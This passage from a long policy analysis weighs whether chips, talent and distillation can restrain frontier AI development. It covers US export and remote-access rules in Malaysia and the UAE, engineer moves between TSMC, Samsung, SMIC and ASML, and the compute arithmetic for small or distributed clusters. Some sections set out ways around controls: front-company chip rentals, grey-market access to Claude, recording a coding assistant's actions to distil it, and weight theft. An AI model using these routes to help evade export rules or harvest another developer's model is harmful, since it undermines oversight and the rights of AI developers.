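A six-month delay in getting compute would probably set Chinese models back by less than six months, because developers can copy published methods and learn from the outputs of stronger models. Compute still limits how many customers these developers can serve. The threshold is low enough to affect large data centres that only run finished models.

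### Tenants, landlords and lenders

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Moonshot, which trains mainly on rented chips abroad, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to all of those chips. Moonshot released models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next would normally arrive around January 2027, but a person familiar with the company thought it might slip to mid-2027. This is also a delay of about six months, but it is an anonymous estimate for one company heavily exposed to the rule, so it does little to confirm ChinaTalk's model.

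Zhipu (Z.AI) may postpone its next flagship model until 2027, although it was reportedly already late for other reasons. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect training schedules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas chips than other developers, which use a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware in China.

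The Chinese developer Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent chips in Europe. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say that Chinese developers are considering renting American and European data centres through local companies without obvious ties to China. The insiders consider this risky and doubt that the developers can find clusters large enough to train new models. Moving to an existing data centre is faster than building a new one, but only if the existing one has tens of thousands of idle chips.

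Under the rule, a data centre operator that keeps serving Chinese tenants without a licence risks "future export restrictions", which would stop it from buying more American technology, though its installed chips would still work. DayOne would have good reason to hesitate before dropping its largest customer, because it could lose most of its revenue. But without new Nvidia chips, an operator would soon have little to offer other customers.

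Lenders may decide before BIS does whether these projects go ahead, because operators borrow heavily to build data centres. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing problems could reduce both a data centre's income and the value of the assets securing its debt. Bankers are already reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips that the Singapore company Aolani Cloud would buy to serve ByteDance, according to the Hindustan Times article.

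Malaysia has chosen to cooperate. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on 18 November to comply with the rule. Six days later, when BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the ministry had operators told not to host or serve them, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

The Malaysian government is willing, but it may not know who uses the chips. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that Johari acknowledged his ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers. Malaysia has required permits for the export and transit of American AI chips since July 2025, but operators never had to name their customers, and confidentiality agreements bind most of them. Some operators provide only the building and power for servers that others own. The government plans to make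 data centres disclose their electricity use and chip imports, and expects to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027, after the American deadline.

Cooperation costs Malaysia less than you would expect from the size of its data-centre industry. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to shift towards American companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are exempt from the new country licence. Malaysia could lose much more by defying the rule, because BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status under American export controls. The rule would be harder to enforce in a country with fewer American customers and less trade to lose.

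### The campuses in Abu Dhabi

The UAE's government wants to make the country a major centre for AI and can pay for the buildings. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and American officials announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, nearly as much as the UAE's only nuclear power plant produces. The campus would cover about 26 square kilometres. Its first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026, and G42's data centre company said in October 2025 that construction was on schedule.

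If cooling and other equipment use a quarter as much power as the servers, 200 megawatts would run about 89,000 Blackwell chips, or about 220,000 H100e. The full 5 gigawatts would run about 5.5 million H100e, more than the Institute for Progress estimates for all of China in 2026. Most of the campus is still only planned, and the eventual total could be higher because newer chips do more work for the same power.

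Chip supply has grown more slowly than the announcements suggested. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. If all were Blackwell chips, that would be up to 1.25 million H100e a year, well above Huawei's output in 2026. The licences announced in November 2025 were much smaller. The Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions, and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance. G42's allowance is between 90,000 and 175,000 H100e, depending on whether the licence counts single processors or modules containing two.

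Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had already brought the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into the country and had licences for another 60,400. Together, these equal about 26,000 H100e when converted by TPP.

In July 2026 BIS reclassified the UAE more favourably for export controls. The November rule kept this treatment, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE need a licence, but BIS presumes it will grant one. A shipment needs no licence if BIS has already approved the recipient and every end user by name. Neither concession lets an operator rent chips to Chinese companies above the threshold, because the remote access rule also applies in the UAE.

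Control over the campus is divided, as the table shows.

| What the campus needs | Who controls it | What happens if they withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and electricity | G42 and the Emirati government | The data centre closes at once |
| New chips | The United States, through licences | The site cannot expand, but existing chips keep working |
| Day-to-day operation | American companies in the clusters they run | Work stops until somebody else can run the site |
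| Spare parts and software updates | Nvidia and server makers | Performance declines over months or years |

Nvidia says its chips have no remote off switch. The United States could order American companies to stop operating a cluster or to end a customer's access to it, but it could not remotely disable chips that Emirati staff had learned to run themselves.

### A laboratory that moves without American consent

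Suppose the United States restricts frontier AI and a laboratory moves its staff and models to Abu Dhabi. As written, the remote access rule would not stop the laboratory, because it applies to companies based in China and other embargoed countries, not the UAE. The laboratory could also take its trained models more easily than before, because the November rule formally repealed an export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS had already said that it would not enforce the regulation containing that control.

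The laboratory would have trouble getting access to chips. BIS could refuse to approve it as an end user, deny its suppliers licences and put it on the trade blacklist. American companies would have to keep it out of the clusters they operate. BIS could also adapt the remote access rule's idea that a data centre needs a new licence when it changes what its chips are used for. That would let BIS, at least on paper, restrict a new laboratory's use of chips already in Abu Dhabi.

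G42 could ignore these orders and give the laboratory its own chips. The Emirati government could also take over an American-run cluster, as the Russian government took over Sakhalin-1 after ExxonMobil left. With 220,000 H100e, the laboratory could perform 10^26 training operations in about five days and 10^27 in about seven weeks, if it could run the cluster efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest models available in August 2025. This cluster could do the same training in less than four weeks.

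If 9 percent of the chips failed each year, the upper rate suggested by Meta's experience, three-quarters would still work after three years without replacements. Better methods could more than make up for the loss. Even at the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, threefold a year, the remaining chips could after three years do about 20 times as much work as the full cluster could with the original methods. The laboratory would still fall behind developers elsewhere that kept receiving new chips, but under a wide restriction there might be few such developers.

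The main deterrent for the UAE would be losing the rest of the 5-gigawatt campus and its access to each new generation of chips. Huawei has few chips to spare as replacements. The UAE's large investments in the United States, including a stake in OpenAI's American data centres through the state-backed fund MGX, would also be at risk. A single laboratory is unlikely to be worth that much to the UAE, though a government that believed the laboratory was close to a decisive advance might judge differently.

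American leverage over the UAE will weaken as the campus fills. When G42 has the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips and expects millions more, refusing to sell the rest is a severe threat. If it already had the equivalent of 5 million, it could defy the United States and keep enough compute for several frontier laboratories. The United States could keep more leverage by delivering chips in yearly batches and keeping most of them under American operators, as the 2025 agreement proposed, but it would still rely on the Emirati government not to seize them.

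## Researchers and engineers who change country

Frontier AI needs skilled people as much as chips, and few people have experience training the largest models. The laboratory in Abu Dhabi would have little use for 220,000 H100 equivalents if its researchers had stayed in California. Governments can license chip shipments, but most have no easy way to stop an engineer from moving abroad.

### Where leading researchers work

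China now has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*, though nearly half of them are students. Analysts usually count researchers as leading if they have had a paper accepted at NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI conference, which accepts about a quarter of submissions.

MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed, sampled these authors in 2019 and 2022 and used each author's first degree as a rough guide to their country of origin. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports many of the earlier figures in the table.

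| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | 50% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | – | 12% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Took a first degree in China and remained there (share of Chinese graduates) | About a third | 58% | 68% |
| Took a graduate degree abroad and returned to China (share of Chinese graduates with foreign degrees) | 12% | – | 28% |

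The American share nearly halved between 2019 and 2025, but the number of papers NeurIPS accepted rose from about 1,400 to more than 5,000, so the United States probably had more leading researchers in 2025 than in 2019. The fall in its share therefore does not mean that researchers left in large numbers. China's share grew because more Chinese students entered the field and stayed at home.

Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere, a loss of about 2 percent a year. The sample is small and leaves out younger researchers who never came to the United States. The ten who went to China mattered more than their number suggests, since two founded companies and two took senior posts at large technology firms. More recently,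 Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

Counts of NeurIPS papers probably understate American strength, because Chinese academics often need such papers for promotion, while the leading American laboratories publish little of their best work. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that far more of the top 2 percent of researchers still worked in the United States than in any other country.

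The measure is also too broad to show who could build a frontier model. With between six and seven authors a paper, the 2025 conference had roughly 35,000 author credits, and some people had more than one. The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including designers and marketing staff. A new frontier laboratory would therefore need only a very small share of these researchers, although they would need the right experience.

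### Training models, making chips and building tools

People who train models design the network, prepare the data and keep a run going when some of its thousands of chips fail. They can learn many of the methods from published papers and take their experience anywhere that has enough chips. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in China in 2023. By 2025 the company was releasing some of the strongest openly available models, although it trained them mainly on rented foreign chips. A country may not even need researchers who studied abroad. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree.

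80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes on AI policy, describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They had rented about 300 servers there, and they carried their training data because sending it over the internet could have taken months. If each server held eight chips, the trip allowed four people to use about 2,400 chips.

Chipmaking skill is harder to use in another country. Process engineers adjust hundreds of steps so that they work together, and much of what they know concerns particular machines and materials. To use that knowledge, they need a factory with similar equipment and colleagues who understand the other steps. Building lithography machines requires knowledge from several companies, and working on ASML's light source would not teach an engineer how Zeiss polishes a mirror.

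### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song spent 17 years at TSMC and helped develop several generations of its chips. TSMC passed him over for promotion and later moved him to a small unit working on older technology. He left in 2009 and began teaching at a South Korean university backed mainly by Samsung, then TSMC's rival for the most advanced orders. He joined Samsung in July 2011, five months after his non-compete agreement expired, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). Business Next, a Taiwanese technology outlet, says he took between 10 and 20 TSMC engineers with him.

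Liang was an expert in FinFETs, transistors in which current runs through a raised fin of silicon. The electrode that switches the transistor wraps around three sides of the fin, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. At Samsung he shifted effort from an intermediate generation to 14 nm FinFET chips. Samsung released them in 2015, about four years after he joined and before TSMC had an equivalent ready, and won orders from Qualcomm and a share of Apple's.

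TSMC argued that the transfer began earlier. It showed the court that Liang had used a Samsung email address in 2009 and that his university lectures were for Samsung employees. Samsung's older chips had resembled those of IBM, which licensed technology to Samsung, but its chips became much more like TSMC's after 2009. If TSMC was right, Samsung needed closer to six years. Samsung also had thousands of engineers of its own and could buy the same machines as TSMC, so Liang cannot account for all of its progress.

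Samsung lost its lead to TSMC, which mounted a large research effort, won back all of Apple's orders for the next chip and has stayed ahead since. Liang could bring Samsung what TSMC knew when he left, but Samsung still had to match the improvements TSMC's engineers made afterwards.

In 2017 Liang moved to SMIC in China, after asking to choose a team of 200 Taiwanese and South Korean engineers. SMIC began selling 14 nm chips about two years later. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with SMIC's 7 nm chips, five years after TSMC had reached 7 nm. SMIC eventually paid Liang $1.5 million a year and gave him a house worth $3.3 million, according to Business Next. A year's pay and the house together equal about 2 percent of the price of one EUV machine.

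Liang and a former TSMC research chief tried to buy an EUV machine for SMIC, but the US government blocked the sale. Liang was still co-chief executive in October 2026, according to SETN's *梁孟松低調神隱4年？* (2026). After nine years under Liang, SMIC still trails TSMC in yield and transistor density. His knowledge helped SMIC get much more from its DUV machines, but it did not make up for the lack of EUV machines.

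### The engineers who left ASML

In 2019, China began an aggressive campaign to recruit semiconductor experts working abroad. Reuters found policy documents offering signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. For the EUV project, recruiters sought recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, who had sensitive knowledge and fewer professional ties. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

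The ASML veterans knew how an EUV machine's parts work together. Someone who takes apart a second-hand machine can measure a component but may not know which dimensions matter or what its designers tried first. Reuters' sources said the team could hardly have reverse-engineered the machines without them. Lin Nan's group, which works on light sources in Shanghai, filed eight EUV patents in 18 months.

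The Shenzhen prototype took about six years from the start of the recruitment campaign, and even with the veterans' knowledge, the team still lacked mirrors as good as Zeiss's. ASML says it gives only selected employees access to its EUV knowledge, so a recruiter would need to hire from several parts of the company and from its suppliers. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the claim that the veterans were decisive, but the claim fits the long gap between 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, and the completion of the prototype.

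### What the law can hold

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security barred "US persons" without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone physically in the United States. The ban applies even if the work involves no American goods or technology. It covered factories making processors with FinFETs at 14 or 16 nm and below, along with some advanced memory. Within days ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Chinese factories.

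BIS narrowed the rule a year later by exempting Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries. The rule never covered most Taiwanese, South Korean or Dutch engineers working outside the United States, and it restricts work on chipmaking, not on training models. People can also give up the legal status that makes the rule apply to them. Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen when BIS issued the rule, but his company's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese.

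Trade-secret law protects documents and particular methods, but an employee may generally use ordinary skill and experience in a new job. Enforcement is also slow. A Taiwanese court at first refused to bar Liang from working for Samsung because his non-compete agreement had expired. It changed its ruling on appeal, and in August 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed a ban that lasted only until the end of that year. By then Samsung was already making the 14 nm chips. According to *TSMC Sues Over Trade-Secret Leak to Samsung* (Patterson, 2015), TSMC's former chief counsel said the company had sued partly to send a message to employees and competitors.

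TSMC's action against Liang did not stop later departures. Bloomberg's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025) reports that the company also sued Lo Wei-jen, one of the two men it had promoted instead of Liang, over his move to Intel. Taiwan now also treats some thefts of chip secrets as national security crimes. One charge against a former TSMC engineer carried a possible 14 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC industrial espionage saga heading to verdict next month*.

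Prison deters theft of trade secrets more than a lawsuit does, but only if the accused stays where he can be arrested. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with government support. Many American AI laboratories have even less contractual control over their staff because they are based in California, which does not enforce non-compete agreements.

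Visa policy decides who may enter a country, so it is a poor way to stop people leaving. It could even speed up the relocation of frontier AI. Many foreign researchers in the United States hold visas tied to their employer, and if they lose their job they usually have up to 60 days to find a new employer. If a restriction on frontier AI closed their laboratories, some would have to leave, and a foreign laboratory could be the first to offer them work.

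### China's travel restrictions

China has gone furthest in directly restricting AI workers' ability to leave. By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank. By September, the requirement also covered spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). People who travel abroad have more reason to return if their families stay behind.

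Separate rules took effect on 15 September. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they allow exit bans for citizens who break technology import and export regulations. The rules' wording leaves officials wide discretion, and outsiders will learn how they use it only from individual cases.

The start-up Manus shows how a government can interfere with a company's relocation. Its Chinese founders started it in Beijing and moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to avoid American investment restrictions. When Meta tried to buy it for $2 billion in December 2025, Chinese authorities barred two founders from leaving China and later ordered Meta to undo the deal. Even after the move, the Chinese state had power over people who returned or had never left.

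### Liberty and lost immigration

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Treaty law allows limits on this right for national security, but banning anyone who can train a large model from emigrating would punish people who have broken no law and signed no secrecy agreement. Democratic supplier states could more easily justify narrow controls on particular secrets or on paid work for a named project.

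Exit controls may also leave a country with fewer skilled people, because they could deter researchers from coming. Suppose 100 foreign researchers arrive and 87 stay, as in the sample that Sheehan and Zhuang followed. Even a fully effective ban on leaving would gain the country nothing if it deterred 13 of the 100 from coming. The United States would have much to lose, because about 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at its institutions took their first degree in China. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them.

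China faces the same risk, because its restrictions may push ambitious engineers to leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to be put on the list. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh suggests that recent returnees may have made "one way journeys". Others who are still abroad may decide not to go back. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) quotes the economist Alicia Garcia-Herrero, who expects limits on skilled workers to do more damage than limits on capital.

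A government trying to stop frontier AI might accept having fewer researchers at home, since there would be less work for them. But if the researchers who stay away work in a country without similar limits, the government loses some of its influence over them.

### Whether talent is a chokepoint

Tobacco and oil producers can find expertise much more easily than frontier AI developers can. Leaf companies send agronomists to advise their growers, and even illicit cigarette factories can recruit skilled workers. Oil companies move engineers around the world, which helped Guyana start producing quickly, and Russia kept most of its trained oilfield workers when Western service companies left. But a frontier AI team is small, and its members can work wherever they have chips.

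Talent is therefore not a chokepoint for training models under the definition used here. Every project needs it, but thousands of people supply it, each can decide to leave, and universities keep producing more. A shortage would slow a laboratory that already had chips, perhaps by a year or two if it had to build a team from nothing, but by much less if it moved with its staff. A restriction could also make hiring easier for laboratories abroad. Walsh notes that American companies offer some AI staff tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and many of those offers would end if the companies had to stop frontier work.

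Engineers who can build EUV machines come closer to being a chokepoint, because so few companies have trained them. China still hired enough of them to build a prototype. Its remaining obstacle is that the recruits' former employers still control the mirrors and other parts.

The United States could extend the US-persons rule to frontier training abroad. Citizens and permanent residents would then risk prosecution for joining a laboratory that had moved overseas, and many would probably refuse. The rule would stop applying to foreign researchers without permanent residence once they left the country.

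## Chinese models trained with less compute

The case for a chip chokepoint assumes that researchers who move abroad could not build a frontier model without many chips. China's record seems to contradict this. According to estimates reported by ServerNews, American developers have roughly 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six and a half months. If a developer with a sixteenth of the compute falls only half a year behind, supplier states could cut off most of a rival's chips and gain little time.

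### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the gap by how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the time China will need to match today's best American model, which is harder to estimate because it depends on how much compute and talent Chinese developers will have.

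Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap because American labs often wait a while to release their strongest models, whereas Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

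Other estimates are similar or a little lower. DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper on V4 that the model was about three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute's study covered only cyber tasks and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

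Some measures make the gap look much smaller. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, traces that figure to Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The percentage difference between the ratings means little because their zero point is arbitrary. Many everyday questions are also too easy to separate two strong models.

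Harder tests show a wider gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the best American model recently scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, while the best Chinese model scored 47. Part of the difference comes from newly added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse. The article also reports that the lag could grow to nine months if American companies stop Chinese developers from copying their models.

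### Why sixteen times the compute buys only months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), which calculated the 16-fold figure, has tried to explain why the gap is so small. According to ChinaTalk, IFP used the past relationship between compute and capabilities to calculate that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

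A simple formula reproduces the 13 months. Let R be the leader's compute advantage. Let g be the factor by which the frontier's effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, grows each year:

lead in years = log R / log g

With R at 16, the lead is 13 months if g is about 13. That value of g is plausible if developers use about four times as much training compute each year and better methods make each operation about three times as useful. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling of the advantage adds about 3.25 months to the lead. Recovering half the lead therefore equals two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

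Because the formula uses logarithms, even a large compute advantage produces a fairly short lead. The formula implies that if supplier states halved China's compute, its models would fall only about three months further behind. To keep a rival two years behind through compute alone, supplier states would need nearly 170 times as much compute as the rival.

IFP's figures depend on a chip count that nobody can check closely. If Chinese developers have twice as much compute as IFP thinks, the ratio would be 8, the expected lead would be less than ten months, and distillation would have to explain only about three of those months. IFP already counts smuggled and rented chips, so they are not a separate explanation. They help explain why the ratio is not higher, since they make up more than two-fifths of China's supply in IFP's figures, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls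 will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

The estimate for distillation is weaker still. ChinaTalk says IFP based it partly on experiments by DeepSeek and calls the available evidence scarce. Subtracting IFP's 6.5 months from its 13 gives almost the observed gap, but other advantages and disadvantages that cancel out could produce the same result. If American laboratories are really nine months ahead because they hold models back, distillation and everything else would have to explain only four of the 13 months.

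National totals also don't show how much compute any one developer has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from a fivefold American advantage in compute but expects a lead of only three to six months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China already has enough chips to match the scale of leading American training runs and only needs to concentrate enough of them in one laboratory.

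### How distillation works

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, developers improve the model's performance on particular tasks, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and learns from the attempts that succeed.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because many attempts fail. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries, its developer has to run a hundred attempts, on average, to get one good solution. Another developer can then ask the finished model for a solution and train on the answer, which is a form of distillation. CNAS (2026) notes that companies legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and distinguishes this from "adversarial distillation".

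Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a DeepSeek experiment in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. The experiment shows that distillation can work very well when a small model trains on the full reasoning of a much stronger one. It is weaker evidence for how well distillation would work for a large Chinese model that is already close to the American frontier and has access to only part of a competitor's reasoning.

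Chinese companies have collected a great deal of output from American models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had exchanged more than 180 million messages with its models in five months, with Alibaba accounting for 151 million. But the number of messages is a poor guide to their value. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined earlier accusations and judged that DeepSeek's use of Claude was too small to affect its V4 model. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax's 13 million covered much more, including coding and using software tools.

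Several writers think IFP overestimates how much distillation matters. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that distillation is useful but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress.

According to the post, training on frontier output gives a new model a good start at reasoning, but Chinese developers would keep advancing without access to it. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points to original research that Chinese laboratories have published and American researchers have recognised. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to design changes, according to VOA. Both Moonshot and Anthropic, which blames copying, have a commercial interest in the explanation they give.

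American companies are now making distillation harder, which may show how much it helped Chinese developers. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. If distillation saves Chinese developers half a year, their progress should slow noticeably. But that effect will be hard to separate from the effect of the American rule on rented chips, which began at about the same time.

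The defences are also incomplete. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of Chinese resellers who provide access to Claude through other countries. An American model working as a coding assistant edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer, so the customer can record those actions even if the model's reasoning stays hidden. A Chinese developer can then run the code, keep the examples that work and train on them.

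### Other advantages of following

ChinaTalk uses the cycling term "drafting" for everything a developer gains by staying close behind a leader. Followers can read about methods that American laboratories have already tested, and can buy training data and reinforcement learning environments for less a few months after they go on sale. They also avoid paying for many of the experiments that failed.

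Chinese laboratories have made important discoveries of their own. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says they lead the world in research on making models more efficient, and cites DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a model needs while it runs. But American laboratories can also use published Chinese methods, and they have more compute for testing new ones. Better methods are therefore a stronger explanation for the fast progress in both countries than for the small gap between them.

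Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought distillation could help ByteDance catch up but was unlikely to put it ahead. If American laboratories stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would need more compute for each further advance. Chinese developers' ability to stay half a year behind American ones is therefore weak evidence that they could advance as fast on their own.

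### What 750 chips could train

The same question arises for a small laboratory that hides below a regulatory threshold. The number of operations a cluster can perform in a training run is:

C = N × s × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, s the rated speed of each, u the share of that speed the developer uses, and t the length of the training run in seconds. Blablová and Rahman give the H100's speed as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the developer uses 40 percent of that speed and trains for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

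As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would need roughly 160,000 H100s. A cluster of 750 H100s, just below the American licensing threshold for overseas data centres, could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in the same time, about 215 times fewer. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues assumes that each chip does about 2.6 times as much work, but applying that assumption to both clusters would not change the ratio.

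If better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed level of capability by a factor of r each year, the small cluster reaches the level of the large one after:

years = log 215 / log r

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis for the rate | Years until 750 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Several published estimates of about 3 to 4 | 4.9 |
| 6 times | An assumed middle value | 3.0 |
| 16 times | Low end of a range for some capability levels | 1.9 |
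| 60 times | A high estimate that includes copying | 1.3 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the lower estimates of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about 4 a year, and another group of researchers estimated 3.

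The rate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level on a capability index, it identifies the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far, then measures how quickly that minimum fell. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one participant considered rates of 16 to 26 for some levels reasonable or slightly high, and thought 3 was too low.

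The estimates differ partly because those based on pretraining leave out improvements from post-training and distillation, while those based on finished models include them. A laboratory with no stronger models to learn from could not count on a 16-fold yearly improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that some of the best-known improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a laboratory with 750 chips might benefit less than the averages suggest. It also warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

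The result also depends on the size of the cluster. With 10,000 H100s, the shortfall is only about 16-fold, and the laboratory would catch up in about two and a half years at the threefold rate or one year at the 16-fold rate. Supplier states that want a long delay therefore have to stop clusters far smaller than those at the frontier.

### Reaching an old level and staying at the frontier

A laboratory that matches a 2025 model in 2028 is still behind the 2028 frontier. If leading developers increase their training compute fourfold a year and the small cluster stays the same size, the compute gap grows from 215-fold to about 3,400-fold in two years. With the same methods as everyone else, the small laboratory would improve every year but still fall further behind.

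If governments stopped frontier development everywhere else, the small laboratory could eventually catch up. It would probably do so more slowly than the table's higher rates imply, because it would have fewer published methods to use and no newer models to copy. But a government worried about a particular danger, such as a model that can help make a weapon, would care more about when anyone first builds such a model than about who is ahead.

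### Open and stolen weights

A displaced laboratory could download a Chinese open-weight model a few months behind the frontier and use its own compute to improve it, instead of training a model from scratch. A model's weights are a computer file, and a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once a company publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies.

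Running such a model still takes good hardware. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that Kimi K3 is free to download but too large for an ordinary computer, and runs on advanced chips that almost all come from American firms. Chinese companies publish weights partly because they are short of those chips. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explains that a company without enough chips to serve its users can let foreign hosting companies run the model instead.

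Stolen weights could put a laboratory at the frontier at once, perhaps with a model that its developer had not released. The thief could also read the model's full reasoning and distil it without any company monitoring it. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online about a week after the company began giving them to selected researchers. The thief would still need chips to run and improve the model, or another theft to obtain its successor. Chip controls cannot prevent the initial theft, so prevention depends on the developer's security.

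### Training across many sites

A laboratory might also avoid needing one large, visible cluster by spreading a training run over many small ones. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. For a model with 72 billion weights stored at two bytes each, a full update is 144 gigabytes and takes about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

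Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In 2023, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method matched ordinary training in small experiments while sending 500 times less data. Developers can send even less data by compressing the changes.

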